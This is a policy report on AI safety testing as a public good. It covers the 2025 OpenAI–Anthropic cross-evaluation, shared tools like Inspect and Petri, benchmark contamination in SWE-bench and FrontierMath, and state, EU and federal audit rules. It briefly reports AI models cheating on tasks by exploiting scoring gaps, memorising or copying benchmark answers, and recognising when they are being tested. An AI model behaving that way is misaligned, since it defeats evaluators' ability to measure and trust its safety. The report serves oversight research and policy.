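Anthropic learned about weaknesses in its own models and improved its testing tools. OpenAI got outside confirmation that its reasoning models were generally safer than its other models, along with tests in areas it had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing by models. But OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. GPT-5 came out about a month after the testing ended, so the exchange probably contributed little to most of its improvements.

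The public got two detailed accounts of the models' faults, each written by a rival with little reason to hide them. The companies withheld most of the test conversations and removed dangerous details from those they published. Neither gave the other its unreleased models or training data. OpenAI has given more to a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, than it gave Anthropic. It provided the institute with unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, and internal guidance on biological misuse.

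Bowman and colleagues were pleased with the exchange but expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. The exchange took a lot of organising, and each company had to test models it didn't know well. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use could be easier to expand.

### The dispute over access to Claude

On 1 August 2025, between the tests and their publication, news broke that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before GPT-5 launched. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes the terms Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking, which ban customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model.

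OpenAI replied that companies routinely test other AI systems to measure progress and improve safety. It called the decision disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API. OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba later said the dispute was unrelated to the joint tests, and Dataconomy's *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (2025) reports that the dispute involved a separate OpenAI team.

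Anthropic promised to keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. Crouse took this to include OpenAI, but The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that Anthropic did not make clear whether OpenAI would still qualify.

Safety testing is hard to separate from commercial research. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing, but also on how they handled self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material. The second set of tests has an obvious safety purpose, but both sets would help OpenAI see where GPT-5 needed to improve. A law that required access for safety tests would have to override terms like Anthropic's without letting a rival study the whole product for free.

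Companies can sometimes settle this by contract. In August 2026 OpenAI planned to stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor, now called Grok Build, after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought it. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the two companies reached a new agreement in December that sets stronger limits on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. But SpaceX is a paying customer, so OpenAI has a reason to compromise that it wouldn't have with a company that only wanted to run tests.

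### Sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

Developers can also tell each other about dangers without giving each other access to their models. In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that now runs the AI Safety Fund, signed an agreement to share information. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, the Forum's director listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole 2026). The list does not include Musk's AI company.

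The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* includes jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, among its examples of vulnerabilities. A warning about a new jailbreak can help every member fix its models, but outsiders don't automatically receive it. The shared information is therefore closer to a club good than a public good.

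Outsiders know little about how members use the channel. The best-documented case concerns adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese rivals doing this. Copying may be a safety problem if the copy lacks the original's safeguards, but it also takes customers from the three companies, so they would have had a commercial reason to cooperate even if they didn't care about safety.

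Members share this information voluntarily. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage more sharing. Such protections might make companies more willing to report flaws, but they would not require companies to report flaws they preferred to hide.

### The agreement that nobody signed

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second exchange. On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier that year. A summary in Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* says that each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and that neither would have kept the other's data.

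Accounts of what happened next conflict. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* describe the negotiations as continuing. Both rely on The Information, which wrote in its headline only that the companies "neared" a deal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contracts stage and then fell through. Neither company appears to have announced an agreement by early December, which fits Ehsan's account better.

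The failure suggests that a successful pilot won't necessarily lead to regular testing. Ehsan goes too far in seeing the failure as a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape, since the 2025 exchange was voluntary and the companies completed it.

Wider cooperation may be under way. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by mid-September OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. This work doesn't necessarily include testing each other's models, and the three companies don't seem to have published any such tests.

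### When compulsion would add something

Whether developers need a law to make them exchange tests depends on what each gains from the exchange. Suppose testing a rival's model costs a developer $2 million, gives it $1 million worth of improvements to its own tools, and finds flaws that are worth $5 million to the rival. Two developers that test each other's models would each gain $4 million. If a third developer had no useful tests to offer in return, testing its model for free would leave the tester $1 million worse off. The third developer could solve this without a law by paying the tester between $1 million and $5 million.

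But if the third developer expects published results to cost it 10 in lost sales, it will refuse even a free test. Voluntary exchanges therefore tend to attract developers that expect to do fairly well, though the public may learn most from testing developers that don't.

Recent results from the start-up Gray Swan, which measured how often models cheat on a task by exploiting gaps in the scoring, fit this pattern. *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, from UA.News, reports that the seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, with GPT-6.2 Astra cheating 0.8% of the time. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%. A second exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic would not have tested either of those two models. But two other Google models did best against attacks that hide malicious instructions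 in the material a model reads.

Gray Swan's results also weaken the case for compulsion, because the company compared developers' models on common terms without any agreement between the developers. In a study Anthropic published in 2025, researchers in an Anthropic programme and at Thinking Machines Lab had already compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 scenarios. A law would add most by giving testers access that ordinary customers lack, such as to unreleased models, private reasoning and models without their outer filters. The agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026 excluded unreleased models, so making its terms compulsory for all developers would leave out the tests that could still affect a release.

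Requiring developers to test each other's models would not by itself make the results comparable. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own tests and software, and a legislature that wanted a fair comparison would have to standardise both. The number of evaluations would also grow quickly as more developers took part. If six developers each tested the other five, there would be 30 evaluations, whereas a single outside body would need to do only six.

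OpenAI and Anthropic have their own reasons to want rules that cover their competitors. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that both companies lobbied in summer 2026 for federal requirements that would also bind Meta and SpaceXAI. Such rules would stop those companies from avoiding scrutiny but could also raise rivals' costs.

### Trade secrets and hostile testers

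Developers could object that testing exposes trade secrets. Tests through a public API reveal little that a paying customer couldn't find out, but access to private reasoning or unreleased models reveals much more. A rival could also train its own model on thousands of the answers. The 2026 proposal tried to prevent this by banning each side from keeping the other's data, although a company would struggle to prove that its rival had deleted everything. The tester also takes a risk, because the company under test receives every question and could train its next model to pass.

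The 2025 reports show little sign that the companies tried to make each other look bad, although a rival also has a reason to publish unflattering results. Bowman and colleagues concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, and OpenAI reported that Claude did best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Each company showed the other its results before publication and knew that the other was about to publish too. Many of the tests also targeted weaknesses the tester had found in its own models, which may have made the rival look better.

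Two companies that tested each other every year might instead become too lenient, each leaving out its harshest findings and expecting the same in return. Requiring the companies to run a fixed set of tests and publish every score would limit both hostility and leniency, but it would also discourage testers from following up unexpected findings, which is one of the main reasons to bring in a rival. Regular contact between competitors could also create problems under competition law.

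### Sending the tests through a third party

Many of these problems would shrink if a law required each developer to give its best internal safety tests to an outside evaluator, which would run them on every developer's models and publish the results. Developers would still benefit from each other's ideas about what to look for, but none would see inside a rival's model. They might hand over only tests that their own models pass, so the law could require the tests they used to decide whether to release those models.

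Developers already give outside evaluators access they would be unlikely to give a competitor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's evaluators can receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic is giving six staff from the evaluator METR access similar to its own risk team's. Anthropic can ask METR to remove information from a report only if it falls into narrow categories defined in advance. This answers the trade-secret objection fairly well, as long as the categories stay narrow.

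A third-party evaluator may look less hard for faults than a competitor would, particularly if it depends on the developer for future access. But a competitor becomes a much worse choice once test results have legal consequences. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for shared safety thresholds enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, according to *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* (Mitchell, 2026). If failing to meet such a threshold could delay a release, a rival that ran the test could gain months of sales by finding a failure.

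## Open evaluation tools and shared benchmarks

An outside evaluator that tests every developer's models needs software to run the tests and a steady supply of good questions. Much of this is already free to download. The UK government, Anthropic and the industry consortium MLCommons have each built a shared evaluation without being legally required to. But maintaining these tools has proved harder than releasing them, which is relevant to what a law should require.

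### A toolkit, an auditor and a grade

AISI released Inspect, its software for building and running tests of AI models, in May 2024. An Inspect test has a dataset of questions with target answers, a "solver" that gets the model to respond, and a "scorer" that grades the response. The solver can be a single request or a long task in which the model uses tools such as a command line. Inspect can run code that the model writes in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to keep the code from doing damage. It works with models from more than 20 providers, so a tester can put the same questions to GPT and Claude by changing the model name in a command.

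Many evaluators now depend on Inspect. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the evaluator Apollo Research abandoned its own software after trying Inspect for three months, METR has built its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments have adopted it. More than 240 people have contributed code. In November 2024, AISI counted just over 50 contributors, including some at frontier developers.

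Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, automates more of the work. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had already used it in the 2025 exchange with OpenAI, where one model played the user and another scored the conversations. A researcher writes only a short description of a situation, and an "auditor" model acts it out, simulating any tools the model under test needs. The scores cover deception, sycophancy, cooperation with harmful requests and similar behaviour. Anthropic began by testing 14 models on 111 of these descriptions.

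Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, the British government's free software, and has run Petri on every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The government's AISI in turn uses Petri as a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

MLCommons, whose members include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, released the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. The benchmark sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and a group of AI models judges which replies are unacceptable. The chatbot gets a grade from "poor" to "excellent". To be graded "excellent", it must give unacceptable replies to fewer than 0.1% of prompts, while the other grades depend on how it compares with a set of reference models. MLCommons lets developers practise on half of its roughly 24,000 prompts and hides the rest. A business choosing a chatbot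 could use the grade without technical knowledge, but would need that knowledge to use a Petri transcript.

| Tool | What it supplies | Who has paid | Who maintains it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Software for running tests | UK government | AISI and Meridian Labs |
| Inspect Evals | Ready-made tests that run on Inspect | UK government and private donors | Generality Labs |
| Petri | Automated auditor and scenarios | Anthropic, up to the handover | Meridian Labs |
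| AILuminate | Prompts and a safety grade | Member companies | MLCommons |

### Who keeps the tools working

Inspect Evals, in the second row of the table, has the best-documented finances. AISI launched it in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, and Canada's Vector Institute. By September 2025 it contained more than 90 tests. Its users included METR, RAND (a research organisation) and CAISI (the US government's centre for testing AI), but AISI paid for most of the upkeep.

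In 2025 Arcadia Impact asked AISI for enough money to double its team from 1.5 full-time posts to 3. AISI's own budget was tight, and the new three-month, £53,000 contract covered only 1.2 posts. Arcadia calculated that this was about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports and proposed changes promptly. It asked for $50,000 on the funding site Manifund, and several AI safety researchers supplied the money from philanthropic funds they direct. One of them, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

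Poor upkeep wastes the time of everyone who uses the tests. Staff at AISI and CAISI told Arcadia that they didn't fully trust some of the tests and ran their own checks, often duplicating each other's work. Some tests crashed, and others failed without warning, for example because a model had found a way to cheat. Even an unchanged test can go wrong, because an update to software it relies on may change the results.

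The collection grew too large for its maintainers. According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, it had more than 120 tests when it stopped accepting code for new ones on 8 May 2026. Authors now keep their tests in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals only lists them. This makes it easier to share a test, but the author has to maintain it, and an academic who has moved to another project may not. Generality Labs, another London non-profit, now looks after the collection itself. Since at least November, when it released Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), it has accepted code changes only from people it has approved in advance.

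In May 2026, the evaluation non-profit Meridian Labs took over development of Petri from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 8 May 2026). Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI developer, so that others would trust its results, but did not say who would pay for the work. Meridian also helps to develop Inspect, which Meridian founder JJ Allaire created. If Meridian ran short of money, development of both tools would suffer, although anyone could copy the open code and continue the work.

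### Why publish a tool without being told to?

A company that gives away a tool gets other people's improvements for free. The UK AI Security Institute lists add-ons to Inspect from several outside groups, including software from the research lab Transluce for searching and summarising what a model did during a test. Anthropic can use those add-ons because Petri runs on Inspect.

Shared tools can also help companies hire. Petri came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, which lets outside researchers work on safety. At Inspect Evals, one volunteer became the main senior engineer, and another engineer was splitting his time between the project and a contract with Anthropic. An employer can learn more from a year of someone's public code than from an interview. Sharing tools can also improve a company's reputation, which matters particularly if it tells customers and governments that it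 takes safety seriously.

The least public-spirited reason is influence. Whoever writes a popular test decides which behaviour counts as a failure and how to score it. If regulators adopted Petri, Anthropic would have a head start because it has tested its models with it for longer than anyone else. Handing the tool to Meridian Labs reduces this advantage, but Meridian inherits Anthropic's scenarios and choices about what to measure.

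Given these motives, a general duty to publish tools would partly require what developers already do. The motives are much weaker when a test makes the publisher's own model look bad, or when it took years to build and would save a rival the same work. A duty limited to the tests that inform release decisions would cover more of what developers now keep private. But a developer forced to publish has little reason to make its code usable. Arcadia found that research code is generally poor even when its authors publish it voluntarily.

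### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

What happens to shared tests as they age is best documented for tests of capability. In SWE-bench, a model gets a description of a problem in a real open-source program and has to change the code to fix it. Hidden tests then check whether the change works. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon quoted their scores on it whenever they launched a model.

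By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the questions were the cause. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required one particular solution and rejected others that worked. One task, for example, required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. Another 18.8% tested for features that the instructions didn't specify.

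That makes about 82 flawed tasks out of 500, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score roughly 84%. Yet in a later online discussion, *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, SWE-bench co-creator Ofir Press put the top score at 93.9%. That score requires passing around 50 tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible as written. OpenAI's reviewers may have been too pessimistic about some of them, but the model may also have already seen the answers, which would be more worrying.

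OpenAI found good evidence that models have been trained on benchmark tasks. The tasks come from public code that developers commonly use as training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them in its prompts, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

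OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks from the company Scale AI. Other organisations were also switching. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, added SWE-Bench Pro to its public dashboard, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

The replacement did not last long either. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI did another audit. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the whole test. Engineers, working five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the company's recommendation of the benchmark.

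Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their hidden tests let incomplete work pass. A model that passed all of these and every sound task would still score only 75 to 77%, depending on which count is right. The best model scored higher, so it must have passed some tasks by guessing unstated requirements, remembering answers or cheating. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after catching models copying solutions from a project's saved history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

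OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral judge of which ones to retire. However, its examples are public, so others can check them, and it criticised one benchmark it had helped create and another it had recommended. Both audits probably missed some errors. The first covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it would tend to miss tests that were too lenient. In the second, no engineer examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

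### The same problem in safety tests

Errors in a coding benchmark can affect safety decisions. OpenAI uses coding scores in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. If the benchmark's hidden tests reject correct answers, a model may look less capable than it is and may not get the safeguards it needs.

Leaks do more harm in tests of behaviour than in tests of capability. A model that has trained on the answers to a coding test looks more capable than it is, which encourages caution, whereas a model that has learned to pass a safety test looks safer than it is. Petri is less exposed to this problem than a list of questions because its auditor generates a new conversation each time. But models often infer from artificial details that they are being tested, as some did in the 2025 exchange.

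Anthropic has had to keep updating Petri since releasing it in October 2025. *Petri 2.0* (2026) came out three months later, adding 70 scenarios and making the existing approach more realistic. Petri 3.0 followed in May with an add-on that can run a test using the same instructions and surrounding software as the real product. A law that required Anthropic only to publish Petri would have been satisfied by the first release, without any of these changes.

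### FrontierMath's errors and its owner

Keeping questions secret prevents most leaks but not errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research non-profit that has published only 12 of them. The set originally had 300 problems in its three lower tiers and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems and kept 338, including 43 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.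 A customer choosing between two models would therefore have lost little by using the old scores, but a law that imposed duties on any model scoring above a fixed percentage could have missed models whose corrected scores were above it.

The dispute over who paid for FrontierMath began earlier. OpenAI commissioned and owned the first 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50 questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission before it could reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but did not get it until OpenAI was about to announce o3 in December. o3 solved about 25% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2%.

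Epoch disclosed the partnership at that point, but not the ownership and access terms. It explained those in January 2025, after the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* criticised the arrangement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was paying, although Epoch's contract allowed it to tell them. Most had assumed that only Epoch would use their work, according to the post, as reported in The Decoder.

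Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that the organisation should have insisted on being open with its contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this promise, but a verbal promise is hard to enforce. It also wouldn't stop a developer from testing several versions of a model on the problems and releasing the one that scored best. The holdout set was a better safeguard, because Epoch could compare a model's score on those 50 questions with its score on the rest.

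Since then Epoch has promised to disclose any sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. Its funding page now lists OpenAI's payments for the original benchmark and for a FrontierMath data audit in 2026, though not the amounts. A company with a stake in the scores has therefore helped pay to correct them. OpenAI also still has exclusive access to part of the test, which leaves its rivals at a disadvantage that disclosure doesn't remove. The largest gift that Epoch lists specifically for improving FrontierMath is $70,000 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, in March 2025.

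Epoch AI has tried different terms for a newer set of mathematics problems that nobody has yet solved. There are no answers to leak, so it sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions. On its *FrontierMath* page, it promises every buyer the same access and no buyer exclusive access. Each solved problem leaves one fewer for future tests, and the fees help pay for replacements, so developers that use up the test cover part of the cost of renewing it. The result is close to that of a cost-sharing order, although no order requires developers to pay.

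### A duty to publish or a duty to maintain

A duty to publish would produce more tools, but Inspect Evals already had more than its maintainers could look after. If six developers each had to release ten tests a year, someone would have to check 60 more tests a year for errors and make them work with current software. Without funding for that work, the law would shift the cost from developers to non-profits and users of the tests.

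Requiring developers to pay for upkeep seems a better use of compulsion, because suppliers neglect it. It would also be cheap. With the extra $50,000, Arcadia expected £90,000 to fund three full-time posts for three months. At that rate, the posts would cost £360,000 a year, or £60,000 for each of six developers. New questions would add to this. Mathematicians reportedly received $300 to $1,000 for each FrontierMath problem, so replacing 300 a year would cost between $90,000 and $300,000, excluding the cost of checking them.

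Upkeep is also easier to measure than research. A fund can see whether a maintainer answers bug reports within three days, as Arcadia aimed to do, and can pay an auditor to check a sample of questions each year. It would still have to decide which tools deserve support. A fund that paid for every popular test indefinitely might have kept SWE-bench Verified going after it stopped being useful, so the fund would need the power to retire tests and spend the money on new ones.

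The law could treat evaluation software and test questions differently. When more people read Inspect's code, they can find more bugs, but a tester exposes secret questions whenever it sends them to a model on the developer's servers. AILuminate's split between practice prompts and hidden ones is a sensible compromise. Developers can learn what the test covers from the practice prompts, and a much better grade on those than on the hidden prompts would suggest that a model had trained on the practice set.

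Openness seems to matter less for finding benchmark errors than expected. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI published its audit, and the lower tiers of FrontierMath had been secret for about 19 months when Epoch corrected them. In both cases, a systematic review found the errors. But anyone with enough money could have audited SWE-bench Verified, while only Epoch and OpenAI could have audited most of FrontierMath. A law that allowed secret questions should therefore require an organization that no developer owns to hold them, and let a second independent body inspect them.

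## Laws requiring outside evaluation

An independent body can check a developer's safety tests only if the developer gives it access. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden. California has set rules for AI auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them. The European Union requires developers to evaluate their most capable models and expects outsiders to do some of the evaluating. A bill in Congress would go further than any of these laws.

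None of these laws would make developers pay for safety research. But audits could produce public goods if they led to published results or to test methods that other evaluators could use.

### Illinois SB 315

The Illinois law's audit duty covers any developer that has trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes affiliates' revenue in that figure, so a small laboratory owned by a large company can be covered even if it has few sales of its own. Each covered developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property.

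From 2028 the developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with these duties and followed its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to test any models. If the framework sets a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous, an auditor could find that the developer fully complied even though it released a model that other experts would have held back. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but the law doesn't set a minimum amount of outside testing. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a similar description, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, but neither requires an audit.

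The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The final bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, prohibits either from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits payment that depends on the audit's results. The auditor gets access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict copying or note-taking.

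Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but the developer may still make the redactions the law allows. State officials are therefore not guaranteed to see as much of the evidence as the private auditor does.

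The report must describe the auditor's methods. The law lets a developer redact its own trade secrets but doesn't list the auditor's trade secrets as a reason for redaction, so other auditors should be able to learn something from each published report. They will learn mostly about checking documents and internal controls, since that is the work the law requires of auditors.

Illinois will also charge each large developer a "pro rata share" of the state's cost of administering the law, much as New York's RAISE Act does. The money doesn't fund audits or test development.

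### California's rules for auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates an official designation for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law expressly doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations, and those that do pay market rates.

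A developer might still buy an assessment to help defend itself in court. If someone sues over harm from its model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. How much protection this gives is uncertain, and a critical audit that the developer ignored could presumably help the plaintiff.

SB 813 does more to spread evaluation methods than to create demand for evaluations. Each designated organisation must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report summarising its standards and methods. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the Legislature. However, a summary may not give enough detail to repeat a test, and an organisation can redact its trade secrets. An evaluator that has spent years building a good test has a reason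 to redact the details.

The January 2026 version of the bill would have created a new state commission, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). The final version gives the job to an existing agency. The committee names the advocacy group Fathom as the bill's source. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a first-in-the-nation framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

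The second law regulates people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. From January 2029 they must join a public register before selling or conducting such audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The register will include each auditor's standard procedures and the standards it applies, again with trade secrets removed. Auditors can't review their own work or assign anyone who had a significant role in the audited work at the developer in the previous 12 months. The audit report goes to the client, which doesn't have to publish it.

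An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer could therefore write a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative warned that a register without clear standards for auditors would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", wording that partly supports the Chamber's objection. SB 813's working groups could help to develop the missing standards before registration begins a year later.

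California will then have rules for auditors but no law requiring frontier developers to commission audits. Senator Becker's proposal to verify safety spending could create some demand for audits.

### The European Union's Article 55

The EU's AI Act applies to developers outside Europe if they offer their models there. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", regardless of the developer's revenue. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses such a risk. Developers must evaluate these models using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

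The expectation that an outsider will do the evaluation comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), not from Article 55 itself. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must still satisfy Article 55, but it can propose another way to do so.

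Signatories agree that qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test their models. A developer doesn't need outside testing if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception is reasonable for a small company that no evaluator has time for, but it also means that the code requires less evaluation when evaluators are scarce.

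After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, so that they can look for risks the first tests missed. This access is an in-kind contribution to other people's research. A university group that receives it may choose its own questions, unlike an auditor in Illinois, who answers the question set by law.

Developers send their detailed safety reports to the Commission's AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The code encourages cooperation with other companies and researchers, but it doesn't require developers to publish their evaluation methods. A developer can therefore use a good test for a dangerous ability to meet the EU's requirements without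 sharing the test with rivals.

Small and medium-sized companies can comply in simplified ways and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. The EU generally defines these companies by staff numbers and by turnover or assets. A laboratory with 200 employees, billions of dollars in investment and almost no sales could qualify for these provisions while training a very dangerous model.

Unlike the American state laws, the EU's AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, for example when it suspects a systemic risk (Article 92). The developer has to provide access but doesn't choose the experts. Developers have had duties under Article 55 since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later, so there has been little time to see how often it will use its own evaluators.

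### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of outside review. It defines a large developer as one that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each year, a large developer would have to hire an auditor to check whether it had followed its own framework, under rules very similar to those in Illinois.

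The second level covers developers with three-year revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion. These developers would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The organisation would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could follow its framework exactly and still fail.

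The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the response was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

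The public would get a redacted report within 30 days, and the department could review redactions that looked excessive. Officials could see the full report on request. The verifier would have to describe its methods, but the public version could omit trade secrets, apparently including the verifier's own. Verifiers applying for a licence would also have to give the department their benchmarks and methods, but the bill doesn't require the department to use them to create a shared set of tests.

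Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act would also require outside review. It would cover a developer with either high AI revenue or a large research budget, while the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. A company that had spent $5 billion on development but had not yet sold anything would fall outside the FRONTIER Act and Illinois's audit requirement, but Anthropic's draft could still cover it because of its research budget.

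The table compares the main rules. In every case where a law requires a routine evaluation, the developer chooses the evaluator.

| Law or bill | Who must be evaluated | Evaluator's task | What becomes public |
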